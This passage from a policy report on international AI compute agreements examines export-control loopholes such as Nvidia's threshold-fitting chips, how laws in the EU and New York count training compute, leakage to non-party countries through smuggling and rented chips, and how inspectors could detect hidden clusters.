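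A compute cap would affect far more developers than a reporting threshold at the same level. Even developers planning far larger models would have to scale down to the cap, so most of the largest models would probably end up close to it, as cruisers did at 10,000 tons in the 1920s. This clustering would suggest that the cap was an effective limit. Clustering below a reporting threshold is a worse sign, because the authority then gets no reports on models that are almost as capable as those reported.

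### Chips designed to fit American export rules

The best record of this behaviour comes from American export controls, because the limits and the chips' specifications are both public. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The main limit covered chips that met two conditions. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scored 4,992. The second condition was the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

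The rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing just one figure. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with the same processing speed but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800 followed in early 2023. It kept the H100's processing score of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but its transfer rate was 400 instead of 900. Nvidia did this openly and described the A800 as meeting the government's test, so it was using a loophole rather than evading the rule.

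The slower connections were a nuisance, but good engineers could reduce their effect. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rule in October 2023 and acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* that some chips outside the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones.

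The revision dropped the transfer-rate test, as the National Law Review explains, so a chip maker could no longer avoid the licence requirement by slowing a chip's connections. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its score, renamed "total processing performance", was at least 4,800, or if the score was at least 1,600 and the chip's *performance density* was at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

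BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a chip has a score of 8,000 and a density of 10. If its maker cuts the design into four, each quarter scores 2,000, which is below 4,800, but its density is still 10, so the rule still covers it. Developers can similarly undermine a size threshold for registering computing clusters by spreading training over many small sites. To address this, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes adding a memory threshold.

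BIS also created a lower tier for data-centre chips with scores from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or scores of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. To sell these chips to China without a licence, an exporter had to notify BIS and wait 25 days to learn whether the government objected.

About three weeks after BIS released the revision, SemiAnalysis published the specifications of three new Nvidia chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. None of them needed even a notification. Nvidia also released a slower version of its RTX 4090 gaming card, because chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres were exempt from the rule only if they scored below 4,800.

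| Chip | Measure | Limit | The chip's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Transfer rate, gigabytes per second | 600 | 400 |
| H800 | Transfer rate, gigabytes per second | 600 | 400 |
| H20 | Score | 2,400 | 2,368 |
| H20 | Density | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| L20 | Density | 3.2 | 3.14 |
| L2 | Score | 1,600 | 1,544 |
| RTX 4090 D | Score | 4,800 | about 4,710 |

Each of the four later chips is within 4 per cent of at least one limit, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The H20 is especially relevant to reporting thresholds because the limit just above it triggered a notification rather than a ban. The comparison is imperfect because BIS could still refuse the sale after it was notified.

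Nvidia built chips to fit both versions of the rule, but its customers lost much more performance under the second. The H20's score is only about 15 per cent of the H800's, so a Chinese developer would need nearly seven H20s to match the processing speed of one H800. The 2022 rule restricted something that Nvidia could give up with little loss, while the 2023 rule restricted most of what makes a chip useful for training.

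The 2023 rule did not limit memory, however. Nvidia gave the H20 96 gigabytes of memory with a transfer rate of 4 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the standard H100. Generating answers with a finished model depends heavily on fast memory, so the H20 was good for running models even though it was poor for training them. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or its connections to other chips. That summer it changed course and agreed to grant licences.

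So the government changed what it measured twice in two and a half years, each time after Nvidia had designed a product around the previous limit. BIS could do this on its own authority. Parties to a treaty would have to negotiate each change, and the state whose companies had found the loophole might well object.

More measures also make a rule harder to follow. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or give up lawful sales to be safe. BIS rejected the claim that hardly anyone could understand the rule, but it simplified the calculations.

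Buyers can also respond before a limit applies. When companies asked for more notice, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and components. Developers would probably also use the time before a compute cap with a distant start date, by hurrying to finish their largest runs.

### What AI laws count as training

A developer can gain from relabelling its computing only if the law leaves some of it uncounted. The European Union, California and New York all count at least the developer's own post-training.

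The European rules are the most detailed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define the start of a model's life as its large pre-training run. Everything the provider later does to the model, or pays someone else to do, counts as part of developing the same model. A company therefore can't restart the compute count by renaming a fine-tuned version or hiring a contractor for the last stage. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

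The compute used to generate synthetic training data also counts toward the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training, 10²⁴ on generating synthetic text and 1.5 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold even though each stage is below it.

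Developers have to estimate total training compute before the large run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, their notice to the Commission must explain how they calculated it. If it is below, they must keep tracking the compute they actually use for as long as the model exists, since later training could push the total over the threshold.

California and New York now use the same definition of a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds up the compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition does not mention synthetic data, so a developer near the threshold of 10²⁶ operations could argue that the compute it used to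 generate training text was not part of training.

New York's legislature originally went further on distillation, the closest substitute for training compute. The bill it passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Governor Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley reports that these amendments removed the distillation clause. The clause therefore never took effect, and a small model trained on the outputs of a large one is now covered only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

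The European position on distillation is less clear. The Commission defines "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. A small model that a provider distils from its own large one would probably count as part of the large one. If a different company did the distilling, it would presumably have to count the compute used to generate the training text, but not the far larger amount used to train the large model.

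### Who is responsible for a modified model

Many companies further train models that others have released. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes responsible for the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find or estimate the original figure, it should use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model already labelled "systemic risk", that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that exceeds the limit for such a model must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties for systemic-risk models.

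The Commission made the limit relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, and it did not want to discourage work on small ones. It admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third limit.

A model can cross the threshold under this rule without anyone having to report it. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and releases it, and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10²⁴, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The first company stayed below the threshold, and the second added only 22 per cent of the original compute, so it is not the provider by the Commission's test. The Commission could still designate the model because of its capabilities.

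The New York law may have the same gap at ten times the scale. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. If one company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations on a model and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, then on a literal reading the result is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer. A court might instead attribute the total to the second company, since the law counts the original run towards a modified model's compute. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers in New York, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

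New York sets a second threshold at $500 million of annual revenue, above which developers have heavier duties. The law counts the combined revenue of affiliated companies, so a large firm cannot avoid those duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But it counts revenue from the previous calendar year, so a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any sales would have only the lighter duties, however large its models were.

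A provider whose model exceeds the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, which reduces the reward for stopping just short of the threshold. The Commission will consider how far above the threshold the model is, so a model barely over it has a better chance of being released from the duties than one trained with ten times as much compute. The provider must supply the evidence and comply with the duties while the Commission decides. It cannot use its safety measures as grounds for release, because the Commission is judging what the model can do.

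### Do AI developers stay just below the thresholds?

Leading developers seldom publish exact compute figures, so outsiders cannot make a table for AI models as precise as the one for Nvidia's chips. It is therefore an open question whether any of these developers has kept a model under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP to avoid legal duties.

There are reasons to expect little of this in the United States. According to the New York law, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so much of what it requires adds little to their costs. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even a developer willing to break the law would have little reason to spend $3.8 million shrinking a run, as in the example above, to avoid a first penalty of at most $1 million. The incentive is stronger in the European Union, which can fine a provider up to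 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers may also care more about keeping their plans confidential than about the cost of the paperwork.

A cluster of models below a threshold would not be enough to show that the threshold caused it. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B probably both fall below the European threshold. But smaller models are cheaper to train and run, and OpenAI seems to have had commercial reasons for using less training compute on GPT-5.

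A developer's refusal to publish its compute figures is similarly hard to interpret. OpenAI withheld the training compute of GPT-4 in March 2023, before any of these thresholds became law, citing competition and safety. A company that hides its figures from rivals may still give them to a regulator.

To test whether developers keep training runs just below a threshold, researchers would need the actual training compute of every model within, say, a factor of three of it, on either side. They could then check for more models than expected just under the threshold and fewer just over it. If developers are avoiding the threshold, this pattern should appear only after lawmakers announced it, and should be absent at levels with no legal meaning, such as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It should also be weaker among models that developers do not offer where the law applies. Public estimates are a poor substitute,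 since an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two cannot show that a developer cut a run by 20 per cent. Few developers train models this large, so collecting enough cases could take years.

Internal plans would be better evidence, especially if they showed that a developer had reduced a run after its lawyers pointed out the threshold. Researchers would also need records of how many chips each run used and for how long. They could then compare the compute implied by those records with what developers reported, to tell whether a cluster of reports below the threshold came from smaller runs or, as with many of the French firms, from under-reporting.

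## Do limits move AI development to countries outside the agreement?

A developer that faces a compute cap at home could train its next model in a country that has not signed the agreement. Climate policy has the same problem. If European steelmakers must pay for their carbon emissions, steel production may move to countries where emissions cost nothing. Economists call this *carbon leakage*.

If the parties cut 100 units and non-parties respond by adding 20, the leakage rate is 20 per cent and the world total falls by 80. At 100 per cent the agreement moves the activity without reducing it, and above that the world total rises. Only increases caused by the agreement count, so if non-parties would have added 15 of the 20 units anyway, the rate is 5 per cent. Leakage is hard to measure because nobody can observe what non-parties would have done without the agreement.

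### Carbon leakage in models and in data

Production moves abroad when a limit makes it more expensive at home. Emissions abroad can also rise without any factory moving, because when the parties burn less coal and oil, world fuel prices fall and non-parties burn more.

Models of the world economy usually give moderate leakage rates. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 studies in 2014 and found that most estimates lay between 5 and 25 per cent, with an average of 14. The average fell to 6 per cent when the parties also charged for the carbon in their imports. These estimates depend heavily on the models' assumptions. In 2005 Mustafa Babiker assumed that heavy industry had large economies of scale and could relocate, and got rates as high as 130 per cent.

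Estimates from data vary even more. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found in 2012 that countries with targets under the Kyoto Protocol had cut their domestic emissions by about 7 per cent, but that their carbon footprints, which include imports, had not fallen. That would mean leakage of around 100 per cent. Studies of the European Union's emissions trading system, in which companies need a permit for each tonne they emit, have mostly found no leakage. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan looked for it in manufacturing trade, and Antoine Dechezleprêtre and co-authors looked for it within multinational companies that could have shifted production between their own plants.

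Models and data differ partly because the models often simulate stricter policies than governments have adopted. For years European permits were cheap, and the industries most likely to leave got many of them free. Studies that compare regulated firms with unregulated ones also miss the effect of lower fuel prices, because it affects both groups. The Kyoto result has a different weakness. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, just as many countries were ratifying their targets, and its exports would have boomed without any climate treaty. Aichele and Felbermayr tried to correct for this, but that is hard with a single treaty.

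### What would set the rate for AI?

Lower fuel prices have a counterpart in AI. Suppose states agree to limit how many AI chips each may own. Their demand falls, chips get cheaper, and non-parties buy more. In a simple market model, the leakage rate for a small cut is

leakage rate = n·d / (n·d + s)

Here *n* is the non-parties' share of world chip purchases, *d* is the percentage by which their purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent, and *s* is the percentage by which manufacturers cut output after the same fall. With n = 0.2 and d = 1, the rate is 17 per cent if s is 1, 50 per cent if s is 0.2, and 100 per cent if s is 0.

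These values are invented, but s is probably low in the short run, because a chip factory takes years to build and its owner wants to keep it busy. In an open market, buyers outside the agreement would therefore soon own most of the chips that the parties gave up. The parties could prevent this by also controlling exports. A cap on the size of single training runs would displace far fewer chips, since developers could still use all their chips for other work.

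Chips, unlike steelworks, can also be used remotely. A steelmaker that wants to escape a carbon price has to build a new plant, but an AI developer can rent a data centre abroad and keep its engineers at home. Leakage could therefore happen much faster in AI than in heavy industry.

People and companies can move as well. In 2025 Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore. If an agreement covered a party's companies wherever they operate, a developer could not escape the limits by renting chips overseas, but it might escape them by moving its headquarters. Its researchers could also resign and found a new company in a country outside the agreement. Since so few people have the relevant skills, even a few hundred of them might be enough to start a serious laboratory if they could get chips.

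Heim, Fist and colleagues warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that if one country regulates computing providers alone, providers and customers may shift to countries with laxer rules. The big providers already have data centres in many countries, which makes this easier. Malicious users and high-risk projects would have the most reason to go where scrutiny is lowest. The regulating country would lose market share, and with it some of its ability to see what developers are doing. Some governments might compete for this business, as Ireland did for multinational companies with its low corporate tax.

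Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a "compute haven" outside the agreement would struggle to get chips. The companies that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If those states strictly regulated their own developers, they would have little reason to supply a country that was undercutting them. A haven could not rely on stockpiled chips for long, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive.

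These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Heim and colleagues consider a country that acts alone, while Belfield assumes that the chip-producing states act together and are willing to lose sales. If those states do both, leakage through havens should be low. It is uncertain whether they would, since the United States has been selling chips to the country it most wants to hold back.

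### Smuggled chips

The best evidence comes from American controls on chip exports to China. They are an imperfect guide to a compute agreement because the United States imposed them on a rival that never agreed to them. China has more money and motive to evade limits than most countries outside an agreement would, but the United States did not have to persuade China to keep any promises.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied heavily on public reports, so they had to judge how much smuggling had gone unreported.

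Other methods give partial figures. Court cases provide a minimum. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described one network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips. The *Financial Times*, using sales contracts, company filings and interviews, reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025. Subtracting the chips with known owners from the total that manufacturers have sold gives a maximum. The Epoch AI tally mentioned earlier leaves 4.5 million chips, but many of those must belong to smaller lawful owners, so this maximum is too high to be of much use.

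Turning these numbers into a leakage rate requires an estimate of how many chips China would have bought without the controls. A possible stand-in is the more than 2 million H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered for 2026 once Washington was ready to license them (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). Measured against that, 140,000 smuggled chips would be a leakage rate of 7 per cent, 10,000 would be half a per cent, and 300,000 would be 15 per cent. These rates are very crude because the years and chip models differ, companies may order more than they expect to get, and the calculation leaves out renting.

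### Rented chips

As sales of advanced chips to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips were probably smuggled onwards, but it was easier for Chinese companies to rent time on them over the internet. Alibaba, for example, rented compute from the Singapore-based firm Megaspeed, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*.

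It is unclear whether these rentals were a loophole or evasion. An October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not specify whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules. BIS now holds that the 2023 rule prohibited these rentals all along. An agreement on compute could run into the same dispute if it limited "training by" a party without specifying who is training when a foreign customer rents the chips.

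On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to close the gap, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has several parts:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.
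- Exporters also need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. American companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.
- Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the export control system.
- Chip factories and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced chip needs no licence.

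The licence requirement for data centres starts at a combined processing score of 12 million. Data centres that share workloads count together, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The requirement can also apply to chips already installed if the operator starts using them for a Chinese customer. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

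A cluster of 750 H100s is small by the standards of frontier AI, but at half its peak 16-bit speed it can perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. This is three times the MIRI draft's cap and not far below the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. A rule that greatly hinders China at the frontier would still leave enough compute for training runs that the strictest treaty proposal would ban.

The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Trump's efforts to court Xi, and advisers who opposed a trade fight, delayed the rule for months while Chinese firms could keep using American chips. A week after releasing the rule, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its list of restricted buyers.

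Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates that if the United States enforced its rules on renting and smuggling and stopped licensing the H200, its compute advantage over China in 2027 would be 12 times instead of 6. If the American total is the same in both cases, renting, smuggling and licensed H200 sales would supply about half of the compute available to Chinese firms. This is a share of China's compute, not a leakage rate, but it suggests that renting and legal sales matter far more than the smuggling figures alone would imply.

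### China's own chips

In January 2026 the United States began considering licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. Buyers had to accept testing in the United States and a 25 per cent levy, and Nvidia could send China no more than half as many of the chips as it sold to American customers. China then reportedly decided to approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. The Straits Times reported that in November Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" and said China was trying to build its own chips but was probably many years behind.

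Production estimates support him on the size of the gap. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cited figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip, they put American production in 2026 at about 6.89 million and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, or 0.9 to 2.3 per cent of the American total. However, Huawei is not the only Chinese chip designer, and its past output is a poor guide to what China can manufacture. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explains that Huawei had used two obscure Chinese firms to obtain the main component of its AI chips from TSMC in Taiwan. Some apparently Chinese chips were therefore the result of leaks in the controls, not domestic substitutes for foreign chips.

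By 2030, the gap between American and Chinese compute may depend more on Chinese chip production than on smuggling. Rhodium measures this gap as American compute divided by the compute available to Chinese firms. It compares the gap under strict enforcement with the gap under a more transactional policy, in which Chinese firms could rent chips from American cloud companies.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
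|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If Chinese chip output grows quickly, strict enforcement leaves the United States no further ahead in 2030 than the transactional policy does if output grows slowly. An agreement that relied on controlling chip supply might work well for a few years and then become much less effective.

### Would outsiders slow down too?

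Carbon leakage can be negative. If a climate policy leads firms to invent cheaper solar panels, countries outside the policy may buy them and cut their emissions too. Limits on AI could similarly slow development outside the agreement if outsiders depend on the parties for their own progress.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that limits do move AI development to countries outside the agreement. Chinese laboratories are about 6 or 7 months behind American ones, and the article estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the American laboratories. Following includes distillation, buying last year's training data at a discount, and copying methods that someone else has paid to test. The estimate builds on the Institute for Progress's calculation that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as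 the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. That advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and distillation seems to close about half of that gap.

On this view, if American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would slow down too, though by less. ChinaTalk concludes that, even without an agreement with China, limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

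The argument is plausible, but its numbers rest on little evidence. Anthropic says that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect from its models by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the safeguards last, Chinese laboratories will gain less from American progress and so lose less when it slows. A long pause would also let followers catch up, after which their speed would depend on their own research. The argument also does not cover an American developer that moves to a country outside the agreement and takes its methods with it.

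### What could bring outsiders in?

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether each country's AI rules met a minimum standard and whether the country enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if AI had been used to make the goods, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. A country might have to apply both restrictions to become certified, which would prevent it from joining while still trading freely with uncertified countries.

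The ban on importing goods made with AI would be hard to enforce, because a shoe designed with the help of AI looks like any other shoe. The Montreal Protocol's parties had the same problem with goods made with CFCs. Chips are easier to control, so Belfield's version restricts trade only in chips, and lets countries import large numbers of advanced ones only if an international agency has found their AI regulation adequate.

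Finance offers some evidence that certification can put pressure on governments. The Financial Action Task Force, which Heim and colleagues suggest as a model, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being listed reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. But Heim and colleagues point out that governments' interests may differ more over AI than over organised crime, which nearly all governments want to stop.

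The required penalty also depends on how strict the agreement is. In a 2015 model of a "climate club", William Nordhaus found that small tariffs on outsiders could get most countries to join if the club set a modest carbon price, but that participation was harder to achieve at higher prices. By the same logic, a country might accept a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP to keep its access to chips but refuse a stricter cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

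A chip club has its own drawbacks. Belfield expects large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent it, and many states to see it as unfair, as they do the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Heim and colleagues add that it could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies stayed ahead in hardware. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends a softer approach that gives countries different levels of access and uses chips to bargain with states that have not chosen a side. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects fear of companies moving to laxer countries to encourage such clubs, but states' conflicting interests to work against them.

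None of this deals with China, which is too large to treat as one more applicant. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both sides. The threat would work only with a believable promise that trade would continue if China agreed. The existing export controls come with no such promise, since China cannot get them lifted by agreeing to regulate AI. China can make threats too. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that it could restrict rare earths, which American weapons makers need, and that American data centres use many Chinese components.

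Critics say chip restrictions speed up China's efforts to do without American technology. Just Security (2025) claims that Xi responded to the controls by pushing harder for domestic innovation. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which draws lessons from the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc, predicts that controls will weaken over time. It cites Huawei, which came back arguably stronger from American sanctions meant to cripple it, with its own operating system. Restrictions may also help Chinese chip makers by guaranteeing them a home market without foreign competition.

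The usual reply is that China is pursuing self-sufficiency in chips anyway. Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026) quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, who calls this a mandate from Xi. He expects Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's chips while they can and drop them once domestic ones are good enough. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* adds that Beijing knows Washington could cut off supplies at any time, so pausing the controls would not change its plans.

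China's reluctance to buy the H200 even when it was on offer supports this reply. But it also weakens the case for threats, because a government that already turns down most of the chips it could buy has less to fear from losing them. Chinese firms would still be hurt by losing smuggled and rented chips. Even if the reply is right, the 2022 controls may have made China's effort larger than it would otherwise have been.

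The threat of restricting China's chip supply will weaken if China can make its own advanced chips. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, notes that China will probably have them if the important advances in AI take ten years or more. That is not a problem if the threat is meant to secure a deal within two or three years, but it is if an agreement relies on the same threat to keep China in it for decades. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests selling China limited numbers of chips whose quality is pegged to that of Chinese ones. This would keep some American leverage, but it would also give China more compute.

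For most other countries the reply is weaker, because they are not trying to build a whole chip industry and could be content to depend on American suppliers. Threats might push them towards China. Huawei has already bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and the US government hurried to make a counteroffer. Huawei currently makes too few chips to supply many compute havens. If its output grew quickly, a country that failed certification could buy from Huawei, and Belfield's argument against compute havens would hold only if China had also joined the agreement.

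## How much can be hidden, and for how long, before an agreement fails?

A country that joins an agreement can also evade it, for example by training a model above the cap on chips it keeps off the register. The other parties have to discover the breach and respond before that country gains a lasting advantage. No state has ever had to verify a compute agreement, so the evidence on whether states could comes from studies of detection, economic models and the history of arms control.

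### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under inspectors' control. Inspectors must therefore stop operators from misusing monitored chips, bring every newly made chip under monitoring, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to be able to keep monitored chips under control even if a breach comes to need far less compute. Inspectors would visit the data centre, watch it through tamper-proof cameras, measure its power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared computations. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power to the whole site. A lower threshold would make this more expensive because more operators could break the rules, but it would not make a chip in a known building harder to watch.

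Inspectors could also track each new chip, because so few companies make them. As a last resort, states could halt production. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible today because it would be too large and complex.

Finding undeclared chips is the hardest of the three tasks because inspectors don't know where to look. The less compute a breach needs, the smaller the site can be. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, so inspectors have many more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect this task to fail first. They also found that eight sets of proposals for AI agreements focused more on watching known chips than on tracking new ones or finding hidden ones.

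*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that part of the difficulty is logical. A state can easily prove that it has a data centre by showing it to inspectors, but to prove that it has no others, it would have to provide a great deal of evidence about everything else it owns. But the number of chips in the world is finite, so every chip that inspectors account for leaves fewer that someone could be misusing.

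If all new chips went into monitored sites, the hidden stock could not grow after the agreement began, so the search for hidden chips would have to succeed only once, at the start. But the owner of any chips it missed could do more with them each year as algorithms improved.

### What a search could find

Inspectors would start with sales records and other documents. Epoch AI's tally lists the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but not the chips' locations. Its catalogue of data centres covers sites that hold only about 3 million of the chips, or 15 per cent. Epoch AI looked for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so governments with intelligence agencies and a right to inspect would find many more.

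Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, because a million H100s running at half their peak speed could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest cap in any of the treaty drafts, in a little over three weeks.

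Satellites give a much tighter limit on the size of a single site. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, a program that classified buildings from images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four that were smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts and may fail below that. They acknowledge that the figure rests on this one analysis and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

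The number of candidate sites also rises quickly below this size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. The estimate for sites above 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100s, is 10,000 to 30,000. Millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of electricity.

Whether a limit of 10,000 H100s is good enough depends on the cap. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the caps in the treaty drafts, again assuming they run at half of peak speed.

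| Size of cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI draft) | 10²⁵ FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 10²⁷ FLOP (Miotti; Aguirre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |
| 10,000 H100s | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 23 days | 8 months | 64 years |
| 100 H100s | 8 months | 6 years | 640 years |

If the parties chose a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a cheat whose cluster stayed below the size satellites can detect would need more than six years to exceed it, so satellites alone would come close to enforcing the cap. Under the MIRI draft's cap, a cluster a tenth of that size could complete a forbidden training run in under a month. A lower cap gives more protection against dangerous models but is much harder to verify. The advantage of a high cap would not last. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of 3 to 6 a year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP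 today will take 10²⁴ in about four to six years.

These limits also assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If they are, Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Harack and colleagues also make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train a large model across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. The total number of hidden chips would then matter more than the size of any one site, and the parties would have to rely more on sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence.

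### How much time is there to respond?

Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis ends when inspectors find a breach, but a government also needs to find it early enough to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models this problem for two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development for 36 months.

In Gan's main example, one country leads and the other is six months behind. During the pause both stop trying to build more capable models, but they continue their safety research. If the follower secretly carries on, it advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first. As the follower approaches a leader that is standing still, it has less and less left to pick up, so it slows down. If its own research runs at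 a constant speed, then

catch-up time ÷ original lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

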